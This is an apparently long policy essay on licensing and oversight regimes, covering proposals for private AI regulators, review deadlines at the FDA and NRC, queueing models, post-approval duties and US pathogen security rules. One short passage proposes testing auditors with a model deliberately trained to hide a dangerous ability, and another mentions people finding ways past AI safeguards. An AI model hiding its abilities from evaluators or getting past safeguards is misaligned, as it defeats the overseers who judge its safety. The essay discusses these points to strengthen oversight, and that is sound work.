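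The main argument for a private AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, is that it could hire people whom the government can't. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But American courts have held that the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A FINRA for AI might likewise need a government agency to confirm each refusal of a licence, and that agency would need some experts of its own.

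The most common objection is to industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this with a board that has more public members than industry members, though public members can also have conflicts of interest. The article recommends spending AI companies' money on shared testing equipment rather than on the people who define "safe". It also warns that developers currently decide whether evaluators can see their models, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

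Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. The industry regulator FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, but the SEC, a government regulator, also missed it despite repeated tips. Government supervision therefore helps only if the supervisor can recognise a problem when someone points it out.

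The body the industry is now building would lack even this supervision. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted a federal role, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

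A Chinese summary, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and that officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. The body would be useful preparation for a licensing regime but could not replace one, because without a law behind it, it could criticise a release but not forbid it.

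### Auditors and competing regulators

The law professor Stavros Gadinis would give the government a smaller role, with an independent board writing safety standards and private auditors checking that developers meet them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so an AI agency that could block a release would give the president that power too.

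The model is the body that sets international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a group of accountants from several countries. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

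Accounting is a better precedent for writing standards than for enforcing them. Companies still pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a separate board to inspect the auditors. AI auditors would also have a harder job, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model is safe. California registered AI inspectors in September 2026, but Gadinis points out that they have no written standard to inspect against. California's law lets developers design their own safety practices, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that the state needs a stronger system for checking them.

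Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes several private regulators instead of one. The government would authorise and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a private regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Competing regulators could try different methods, and a bad one would not hold back the whole industry. Ball would also have the regulators examine the whole company, because developers change their models almost every week.

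Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, as some device makers did in Europe. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government noticing that a private regulator has become too lax. Protection from lawsuits may also be too small a reward for joining, since it is worth little to a developer that expects few lawsuits to succeed. Shavell's analysis suggests that liability is often already failing in these cases. Because joining is voluntary, a developer that a private regulator turned down could still release its model. The scheme could become a licence only if the law made certification compulsory.

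### Signs that checking has become nominal

Any of these arrangements can decay until the checkers are mostly processing paperwork. Several warning signs are visible before an accident:

- The reviewer learns about important changes late, or only from the applicant's summary, as the FAA did with MCAS.
- Managers often overrule specialists who want to refuse.
- Checkers say in confidential surveys that they feel pressure to approve. Boeing had such a survey two years before the first crash.
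- Applicants always know when an inspector is coming, or inspectors stop coming. Newsday reported in 2026 that FAA managers had told inspectors to examine United Airlines' maintenance remotely when they should have postponed the visit.
- Firms that fail with one certifier soon pass with another.
- Nobody repeats a sample of the checks independently.

A low refusal rate is harder to interpret. It may mean that the checkers approve everything, or that firms with bad products have learned not to apply.

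The regulator can test checkers by submitting products with known faults, as the journalists did with their hip implant. This does not take many attempts, because a checker that catches only half of serious faults has a 1 in 32 chance of catching five out of five. For AI, the regulator could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and send it to the auditors without telling them which model it was.

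## Setting the time allowed for review

A review clock sets how long a regulator has to reach a decision and when that time can be paused. The clock adds to false approvals if it is too short and to false refusals if it is too long. But the review itself often takes up only a small part of an applicant's wait, so a regulator can sometimes shorten the wait without reducing scrutiny.

### The parts of a wait

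Suppose the chlorine firm spends three years on tank tests and wind studies before it applies. The application then waits four months for a reviewer. The reviewer works on it for two months, and stops for another three while the firm answers questions about a valve. The process has taken three years and nine months, including nine months after the application, but the regulator can truthfully report a review time of two months.

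Halving the time in the queue would save two months without making the plant less safe. The active review takes less time, so halving it would save only one month, and the reviewer might miss the faulty valve.

Regulators measure review time differently. The European Medicines Agency allows up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, but stops the clock while the company answers questions. The FDA's clock usually keeps running, though major new data from the company can add three months. Reported times also depend on when the count starts. In early 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the agency had approved two cancer drugs in a record 55 and 44 days. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that those figures were counted from the day the FDA accepted the applications. The approvals took 90 and 104 days from the day the companies submitted them.

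A regulator under pressure can also stop the clock by asking a minor question, or send an application back as incomplete. Publishing the length of each part of the wait, as well as the total, makes these tactics easier to spot.

### Why queues grow so quickly

A queue of applications forms even when reviewers have enough time on average. If one application arrived every three days and each took exactly three days to review, none would have to wait. In practice, several arrive in one week and none in the next, and some take far longer to review than others. Reviewers can't use the idle hours from a quiet week to catch up in a busy one.

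The simplest model of this assumes that applications arrive at random, that review times vary at random, and that one team handles applications in order. The average time from application to decision is then

*1/(capacity − arrivals)*

For a team that can complete 10 reviews a month, the model gives these results:

| Applications a month | Average wait for a decision | Part of that spent queueing | Share waiting more than three months |
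|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 0.4 months | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1 month | 0.9 months | 5% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 1.9 months | 22% |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 9.9 months | 74% |

The active review takes an average of three days in every row of the table. With 9.9 applications a month, a tenth more staff would raise capacity to 11 reviews a month and cut the average wait from ten months to less than one. Losing a tenth of the staff would reduce capacity to 9 reviews a month, and the queue would grow for as long as applications exceeded capacity.

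Leaving reviewers with 20% of their time free keeps the queue of applications short, although a finance ministry may see this as a waste of money.

Real agencies are more complicated, and at 9.9 applications a month the queue would take decades to reach its ten-month average. Long queues more often start with a sudden backlog. If the team received 9 applications a month and closed for ten months, it would reopen with 90 waiting. It could then clear only one more application each month than it received, so the backlog would last seven and a half years.

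### Britain's driving-test backlog

Waits for British driving tests also grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) that the average wait rose from about 5 weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The test still takes about 40 minutes, so almost all of that time is spent queueing.

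The driving-test agency estimates that it could not conduct 1.1 million tests because of the pandemic. In the three years to March 2025 it conducted 485,000 more tests than it would have at its old average rate, or about 160,000 extra a year. About 760,000 tests from the backlog remained in September 2025. At that pace the agency would need nearly five more years to clear them, even if demand were otherwise the same as before the pandemic. The number of people passing the theory test, which learners must pass before they can book a practical one, had grown by 43% in five years.

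The agency has known since early 2021 that it needed more examiners. It ran 19 recruitment campaigns, but so many examiners left that the total rose by only 83, to 1,544. It wants about 400 more. Money may be part of the problem, because the agency loses money on every extra test. A test now costs it about £86, but the standard fee has been £62 since 2009.

In the winter of 2023–24, the agency asked 220 qualified staff in other jobs to help carry out tests. They did about 145,000 extra tests in six months, but waits for other tests, such as those for professional drivers, grew longer while these staff were away from their usual jobs.

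Because driving tests are scarce, some learners book one before their first lesson, expecting to wait months. Resellers use automated programs to book slots, and some learners have paid up to £500 for one. There is little sign so far that learners are lengthening the queue by taking the test too early. Most who fail presumably need another slot, but the pass rate was 49% in 2024–25, close to its ten-year average.

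The official waiting time also understates the problem. It is the number of weeks until the first week in which at least 10% of slots are free, and it cannot exceed 24 because learners can book only 24 weeks ahead. At 70% of test centres it had already reached that limit. The National Audit Office points out that if the agency cut the booking window to 18 weeks, the national average would drop from 22 weeks to 18 without anyone getting a test sooner. The agency now expects to reach its seven-week target in November 2027, almost two years late.

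### Fees in exchange for deadlines

American drug companies faced long waits for FDA decisions in the early 1990s and were willing to pay to shorten them. Under a 1992 law, companies pay a fee when they apply, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepts goals for how quickly it will decide. The goals were at first 12 months for an ordinary drug and 6 months for a priority one. Congress cut the goal for ordinary drugs to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

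KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA gained staff at the same time, so the fall doesn't show how much the deadlines shortened reviews. The queue model suggests that extra staff alone could have cut review times substantially.

The FDA aims to meet its review-time goals for 90% of drugs, and no law requires it to. But every five years Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, which gives the agency a strong reason to meet those goals. A refusal counts as a decision, so a reviewer who still has doubts on the last day doesn't have to approve the drug.

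*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs approved over the same years.

These percentages represent only about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so a few mistakes in the data could greatly change the gap between them. If four of the 14 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from nearly fivefold to about twofold. The FDA disputed the data, arguing that the study had misclassified some drugs.

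In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

Another explanation is that drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often. This is hard to rule out because the 216 other drugs in the 2008 study included quick, easy approvals. Still, rushed decisions are a plausible cause, and the Harvard researchers' proposed remedy would carry little risk. Psychiatric Times reports that they wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as fast.

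### Drug reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would shorten its review of a drug to one to two months. A company could receive one if its drug served a national priority, such as lower prices or domestic manufacturing. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the legal standard for approval stayed the same. Reviewers could start reading parts of an application before the company had finished the rest, and they discussed each drug with a panel of senior officials.

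By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, adds that the agency had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May. The health department denied a Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the scheme.

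Part of this speed came from choosing easy cases. FDA staff picked some of the early drugs because they could review them quickly, the Associated Press reported in January 2026. For example, the FDA approved a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy 54 days after the company applied, but it already had years of data on the lower dose. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, has stressed that different applications need different amounts of time, according to Bloomberg Law.

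Reading an application in parts shortens the wait without reducing scrutiny, but some of the other shortcuts did reduce scrutiny. The FDA normally takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete. Eli Lilly wanted this done in one week for its weight-loss pill, and the FDA agreed to two. A person involved told the Associated Press that important chemical data seemed to be missing. When reviewers objected, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

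However, Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had delayed decisions on two voucher drugs because of concerns about safety or effectiveness, including the death of a patient. A very short review target is less dangerous if reviewers can miss it when they find a problem.

It is too early to tell whether the fast approvals were less safe, and 12 drugs may never be enough to show it. If each drug had the 14% risk that Carpenter and colleagues found near the old deadlines, there would be a 16% chance that none of the 12 developed a serious problem. If each had the 3% risk they found for the other drugs, that chance would be 69%.

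### Eighteen months for a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it typically takes 36 months to review an application to build a reactor, according to Utility Dive. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 on keeping existing ones running. Under the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the time limit runs from the first step the rules require and should pause only when the applicant is at fault.

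The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which, according to the order, rewards slow reviews. The order therefore enforces the deadlines by capping the fees. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reports that the NRC introduced the caps in June 2026. Once a review reaches the cap, the applicant stops paying for further work. If the decision is late, the applicant does not automatically get a licence. The cap gives the NRC a reason to waste less time, but also to ask fewer questions.

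The NRC says its new schedules are about 47% shorter than the old ones on average. The best-known result so far is the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the NRC first aimed to decide by August 2026. It later brought the target forward to the end of 2025 but missed the new date by three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

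The permit took about two years, five months less than planned but still more than 18 months. The order can't account for all of the time saved, because the application was already 14 months old when Trump signed it, and a 2024 law had already required the NRC to become more efficient. TerraPower also needs a separate licence before it can run the reactor.

The NRC set an 18-month review schedule for Long Mott, a plant with four small reactors in Texas. X-energy, the company behind the reactors, partly credits this schedule to its talks with the NRC, which began in 2018. The NRC received the application in March 2025 and planned to finish its safety evaluation by November 2026, according to Power Magazine. That is 20 months after the application and about eight years after the talks began, so the 18-month schedule covers only part of the wait.

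Staff hours help to show whether a regulator has sped up reviews by cutting waiting time or by cutting scrutiny. If applications only spend less time waiting, the hours of work on each one stay the same. The NRC's *Report to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget* says that the environmental review for TerraPower took 17 months instead of 24, and 8,000 staff hours instead of an estimated 15,000. For work on existing reactors, the NRC has cut its estimates of staff hours by about 35%.

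The NRC is therefore doing less work on each application than it expected. Some of the hours cut were probably wasteful, since the agency says it has reduced duplication and asked applicants simpler questions. The original estimates may also have been too high. But an outsider can't tell from the hours alone whether the missing work was repeated calculations or useful checks. The NRC could find out by having a second team check a sample of finished reviews for anything important that the first team missed.

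The order also required the NRC to cut staff but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. If those teams don't grow as fast as the number of applications, the deadlines will become harder to meet without reducing scrutiny. Accident records won't show whether the deadlines affect safety for a long time, because no reactor approved under the new deadline is running yet and serious accidents are rare.

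### What cuts queueing and what cuts scrutiny

There are several ways to shorten a wait, and they affect different parts of it.

| Method | Effect on the wait | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Shortens the queue | None, or more scrutiny |
| Early meetings | Fewer pauses for questions, but more time before the application | Little, if reviewers stay independent |
| Approved standard designs | Less repeated work | Little, if each copy matches the design and suits its site |
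| Reliance on foreign decisions | Shortens active review | Replaces some of the regulator's own checks |
| Priority lanes | Shorter queue for some applicants, longer for others | None, if reviewers do the same work |
| AI-assisted review | Shortens active review, and so the queue | Depends on how well staff check the results |
| Default approval | Ends the wait at the deadline | Removes any checks that remain |

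Hiring more staff is the safest way to reduce delay when most of it comes from queueing, but trained reviewers are hard to find, as Europe learned with its device certifiers. Fees help only if they pay for new reviewers and cover the cost of each review. A regulator also has to hire before the queue forms, because new reviewers take time to train.

Early meetings can prevent an applicant from spending years on the wrong tests. They can also make the official figures look better than they should by moving work to a period that the clock doesn't cover, as in the Long Mott case. A regulator that has helped to plan the evidence may find it awkward to reject that evidence later, so it makes sense for someone else to take the final decision.

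Once a regulator has approved a standard design, it doesn't have to review that design again for each project. After the NRC has approved a standard reactor, such as NuScale's, a company that wants to build one mostly has to show that its site is suitable. However, a mistake in an approved design will affect every reactor built to it. The NRC has also settled common environmental questions for new reactors in a general statement published in April 2026, which it expects to cut the hours for an environmental review by 40%.

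Britain's medicines regulator has relied on foreign decisions since January 2024. It can decide on a drug in 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others if a trusted regulator such as the FDA has approved it. This saves effort when the foreign review was good and British patients are similar to those in the trials. But if every country copies the first decision, no regulator checks it independently. In 2026 a British reviewer also had to consider that the American approval might have come through the voucher scheme.

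#### Priority lanes

A priority lane works best when few applicants can use it, because it doesn't increase the number of reviews and so makes other applicants wait longer. For the team that can do 10 reviews a month and receives 9 applications, sending a tenth of applicants to the front of the queue cuts their average wait from a month to about six days and adds about three days to everyone else's. If half go to the front, that half waits about eight days and the rest wait more than seven weeks.

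The voucher scheme shows how hard it is to limit the number of products given faster review. It began as a pilot for no more than five drugs and had grown to 18 vouchers by January 2026, according to the Associated Press. Meanwhile, the FDA's drug centre had lost 20% of its staff in a year.

Faster review should also go to the products that people need most. Under an older American scheme, a company that develops a drug for a rare childhood disease can receive a voucher for a six-month review and sell it to another company. *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines* explains that the buyer can use the voucher on a drug that would not otherwise qualify. The scheme encourages research on rare diseases, but it also lets a company pay to move an ordinary drug ahead of others.

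Some fast routes to drug approval change the evidence required as well as the speed. *Expedited pathway portfolios, trial complexity, and FDA approval timelines* distinguishes priority review, which shortens the FDA's review, from routes that let a company rely on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, instead of showing that patients live longer. The second kind of route can save years of trials, but regulators should state openly that it does so by lowering the standard of proof.

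#### AI-assisted review

An AI tool can check that an application is complete, find inconsistent numbers and compare a design with earlier ones. Even a modest saving in review time could shorten a long queue. In the earlier example with 9.9 applications a month, cutting the time each review takes by 10% would reduce the average wait from ten months to about 25 days.

If a regulator uses an AI model to check applications, reviewers may stop reading the evidence themselves. The check may also lack independence, which was a problem between Boeing and the FAA. If the applicant used the same model to write its safety case, both may miss the same fault. The regulator can test the model as it would test a human checker, with old applications that contain known errors. It would be safest to start with clerical checks, where mistakes are easy to correct, and to spend some of the time saved on harder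 questions.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

Under default approval, an applicant gets permission if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. American clinical trials work roughly like this. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA its plans, unless the agency objects. The rule is reasonable because early trials are small, doctors watch the patients closely, and the FDA can stop a trial at any time.

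Automatic permission when a review deadline passes is harder to defend for a product that spreads widely. From the late 1970s until 2016, an American company could generally start making a new chemical 90 days after it notified the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. Congress then required the agency to rule on the safety of each new chemical before production could begin. Since then, the agency has often taken much longer than 90 days. The change reduced the risk that a dangerous chemical would go into production, but it also delayed safe ones.

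Default approval does the most damage when a regulator is overloaded. If 12 applications arrive each month and the staff can properly review only 10, at least one in six will get permission without a full review. These are likely to include the long and difficult applications, which often need the most scrutiny. An applicant with something to hide could improve its chances by sending thousands of pages of confusing evidence. Regulators can protect themselves by refusing any application they haven't finished reviewing, but then they will refuse some safe products.

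Under the default approval in the Cicero Institute's bill for medical AI, a state that received many applications at once would have to hire reviewers quickly or let unexamined systems treat patients. A 30-day period for testing frontier models could cause the same problem if several developers finished their models in the same month.

A regulator can face consequences for missing a deadline without an unchecked product reaching the market. It could refund the fee, publish its reasons for the delay and pass the case to a named senior official, who would have to decide by a second date. If the product carries little risk on a small scale, the regulator could temporarily allow the applicant to supply a few customers. A reactor, a dangerous pathogen or an AI model whose weights cannot be recalled after release should remain prohibited until the regulator approves it.

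## Setting duties after approval

A regulator approves a product on the evidence available at the time, but people may use it for decades. A trial of a few thousand patients can miss a side effect that kills one in 10,000. The product may also change, for example when a developer gives an AI model access to the internet. Licence holders can also get careless, as when a chlorine firm passes its inspection and then skips the next year's valve checks. Most licences therefore impose duties that continue after approval, and the regulator can withdraw the licence if the holder neglects them.

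### Incident reports and inspections

Incident reports are good at revealing unusual harms. Suppose a million people take a new drug that kills one in 10,000 of them through a kind of liver failure that would otherwise kill one person in a million. Doctors would see about 100 deaths where they expected one, so even patchy reporting would reveal the problem.

Now suppose the drug causes heart attacks, which would have killed 1% of these patients anyway. There will be about 10,100 deaths instead of 10,000. Chance typically moves a total of that size by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so even perfect reporting wouldn't show whether the drug was to blame. The regulator would need records on at least ten times as many patients, and on similar people who didn't take the drug. Reports about an AI model would likewise quickly show that it had shut down a hospital's computers, but not that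 it had slightly increased a common kind of fraud.

Reports of near misses can also help a regulator find a faulty procedure before it kills someone. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The *2024 Annual Report* of the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses these laboratories, lists 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts that year. A "release" can be as small as one worker's exposure, and none of the 273 made anyone ill. Laboratories would probably report fewer incidents if every report led to a penalty, so it makes sense to punish concealment much more harshly than an honest mistake.

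Inspections can find problems that licence holders don't report or don't know about. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when it covered 230 laboratories. Inspectors also need to report quickly, because a laboratory may not fix a fault until it hears about it. According to the programme's *Inspection Report Processing* summary for 2025, reports took an average of 19 working days, and 88% met the 30-day target.

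### Renewal and the threat of withdrawal

Permission with a renewal date ends unless the holder shows that it should continue. Pathogen laboratories have to renew at least every three years. Renewals can create a queue if they all fall due together, as Europe's medical device certificates did, so a regulator should spread out the expiry dates.

Between renewals, a regulator can suspend a licence until the holder fixes a problem, or revoke it. These threats are weak if firms know the regulator won't carry them out. Suppose breaking a safety condition saves a firm $10 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $1 billion. The threat works if the firm sees more than a 1% chance each year of losing the licence. But if half the country's hospitals depend on the product, the firm may reasonably put the chance near zero. A $50 million fine that it has a 50% chance of paying would then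 deter it better.

Smaller penalties are therefore useful even when the regulator can revoke a licence. It can forbid the firm to take on new customers, or suspend only the dangerous use, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. It could also reduce the harm of withdrawal by requiring hospitals to keep a second supplier, or by requiring the firm to write a plan for an orderly shutdown before it gets the licence. Software is unusual because a developer can often restore the previous version. If an AI developer had to keep its last approved model ready to run, users could go back to it when the regulator withdrew a faulty new one.

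The pathogen programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It put one laboratory on a voluntary plan to correct its faults, referred one for possible penalties and notified the FBI of 14 matters. The programme attributes the small number of problems to good compliance. That may be right, but a regulator reluctant to close laboratories would produce similar figures.

### Early permission for later evidence

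Regulators sometimes approve a product before the evidence is complete, on condition that the firm supplies the rest later. The FDA has done this for drugs since 1992 under its accelerated approval programme.

For a serious disease, the FDA can approve a drug based on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit exists. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

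Some of these drugs have greatly improved cancer treatment. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives the example of pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer. Others proved no better than standard care. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, counted 66 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2009 and 2022. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 15 of them (23%) for this reason. This failure rate makes the confirmatory trials important, but it doesn't mean that the programme is a mistake, since patients got the other drugs sooner.

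Those trials are often late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, which covers approvals from 2012 to 2021, found that companies missed the deadline for more than half of the trials and faced few consequences.

Companies that doubt their drugs have an incentive to finish confirmatory trials late. Suppose a drug earns $500 million a year and its maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the trial will fail. Finishing three years late would bring in an extra $750 million on average, because half the time the company would keep three years of sales it would otherwise have lost. A company that is confident in its drug gains much less from delay.

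A delay in reaching full approval may therefore be a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won full approval. Those with safety concerns or low benefit at the start took longer to get it, while drugs that did very well in confirmatory trials got it sooner. Trials can also be slow for reasons unrelated to a drug's benefit or safety, such as a shortage of patients with a rare cancer.

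A drug could stay on sale for years after a failed trial. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* compares several remedies that Congress considered. One bill would have made approval even easier. Another, as first introduced, would have ended an accelerated approval automatically after five years if the company had not confirmed the drug's benefit. Automatic expiry makes the threat of withdrawal credible because no official has to make an unpopular decision. However, it would also remove good drugs whose trials were slow through no fault of the company.

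A law that Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The timing matters because patients have less reason to join a trial, and risk getting a placebo, once they can get the drug from their own doctor. Companies must report their progress every six months. The law also replaced the process for withdrawing approval with a faster one that still lets companies appeal. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* calls the old process lengthy and "unduly constrained".

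These powers deal with slow procedures, but the FDA still has to be willing to take a drug away from patients who believe in it. A regulator that wants to use early permission elsewhere should set the deadline for the later evidence, and the standard it must meet, before anyone depends on the product.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical device manufacturers normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. This is awkward for AI software, which developers may want to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

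The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that companies submit a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans, and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy ones. The company couldn't release a version that failed, and it would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

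A fixed pass mark also avoids the problem with the hip implants, where each design only had to resemble an earlier one. But the manufacturer runs the tests itself, so the plan is a form of delegated review. The regulator should sometimes repeat the tests, and the manufacturer shouldn't be able to train its software on the test scans.

The approach suits changes whose effects are fairly predictable, so it is less suited to a frontier model, which can gain abilities its developer didn't plan from a new round of training. A plan for such a model would need to list the results that would stop a release as well as the changes the developer intends to make.

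A sensible general rule is to reopen the review when a change or new discovery undermines something the original approval relied on. This rule might apply to an AI model as follows.

| What happens | What the developer does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A minor fault in the display | Fixes it and keeps a record | The safety evidence still applies |
| Retraining for the same use | Follows the agreed plan | The regulator has already reviewed the tests |
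| New tools, such as the ability to run code | Applies for a new review | The model can cause harm in new ways |
| A higher score on a dangerous skill than the approval allowed | Holds the release and applies for a new review | The safeguards may now be too weak |
| A plan to publish the weights | Waits for a new review | Nobody can reverse it |
| Someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards | Reports it, and the regulator reopens the case | The original evidence was wrong, although the model hasn't changed |

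Because small changes can add up, any limit should apply to the total change since the last full review. Requiring approval for every change would avoid the problem but would create a lot of work. The pathogen programme approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, or about four for each laboratory. More than half changed the description of a laboratory's work. An AI developer that updated its models every week would need 52 approval decisions a year.

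### How the United States secures dangerous pathogens

Security conditions are among the hardest to maintain after approval, because a single lapse can be enough for a theft. The American rules for pathogens include such conditions.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that Harris used a false letterhead to pass off a house in Ohio as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious only after Harris phoned to complain about the delay. No law prohibited the purchase, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

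Congress responded with a law that led to rules in 1997 requiring laboratories to register if they sent or received listed pathogens. A laboratory that had held anthrax for years without sending or receiving any didn't have to register. This gap became clear in 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the government's list was probably incomplete.

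Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession. A laboratory may not hold a listed pathogen without a certificate, which the government can refuse to issue. This permission, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls "registration", is therefore a licence in the sense used here.

The government also vets each person who could gain access to a pathogen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, approval lasts at most three years. The law bars several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, and the government may refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of links to terrorism. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people.

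A records check won't stop a trusted employee with a clean record. The spores in the 2001 anthrax attacks seem to have come from a federal laboratory, and the FBI's main suspect was Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens have had to assess staff before giving them access and monitor them for warning signs afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* suggests annual performance reviews and repeated checks of criminal records. These laboratories also need three physical barriers, an intruder alarm and a plan for keeping the doors secure in a power cut.

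Laboratories must also keep an inventory and check it again after events such as a move, a theft or the departure of a lead scientist. Keeping it accurate is difficult. In February 2009 the Army's main laboratory for these pathogens suspended its research because its records were unreliable, and it then found more than 9,000 vials that its database didn't list. Even a perfect inventory can miss a theft, because a thief can take a trace of bacteria, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in place.

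The rules can also be hard to relax. In *Trimming tiers*, Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025) found no published criteria for taking a pathogen off the list. They argue that listing a pathogen discourages the research on vaccines and treatments that would make it less dangerous, which keeps it on the list. The government does sometimes remove pathogens, and in January 2025 it dropped three species of *Brucella* that were among the most commonly registered. But clear criteria would give laboratories a goal to work towards.

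### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the rules' effect on research in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, excluding those the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles. They then compared the totals with research funding recorded in a National Institutes of Health database and a RAND Corporation database. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

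| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, so the new rules can't have caused all of the increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

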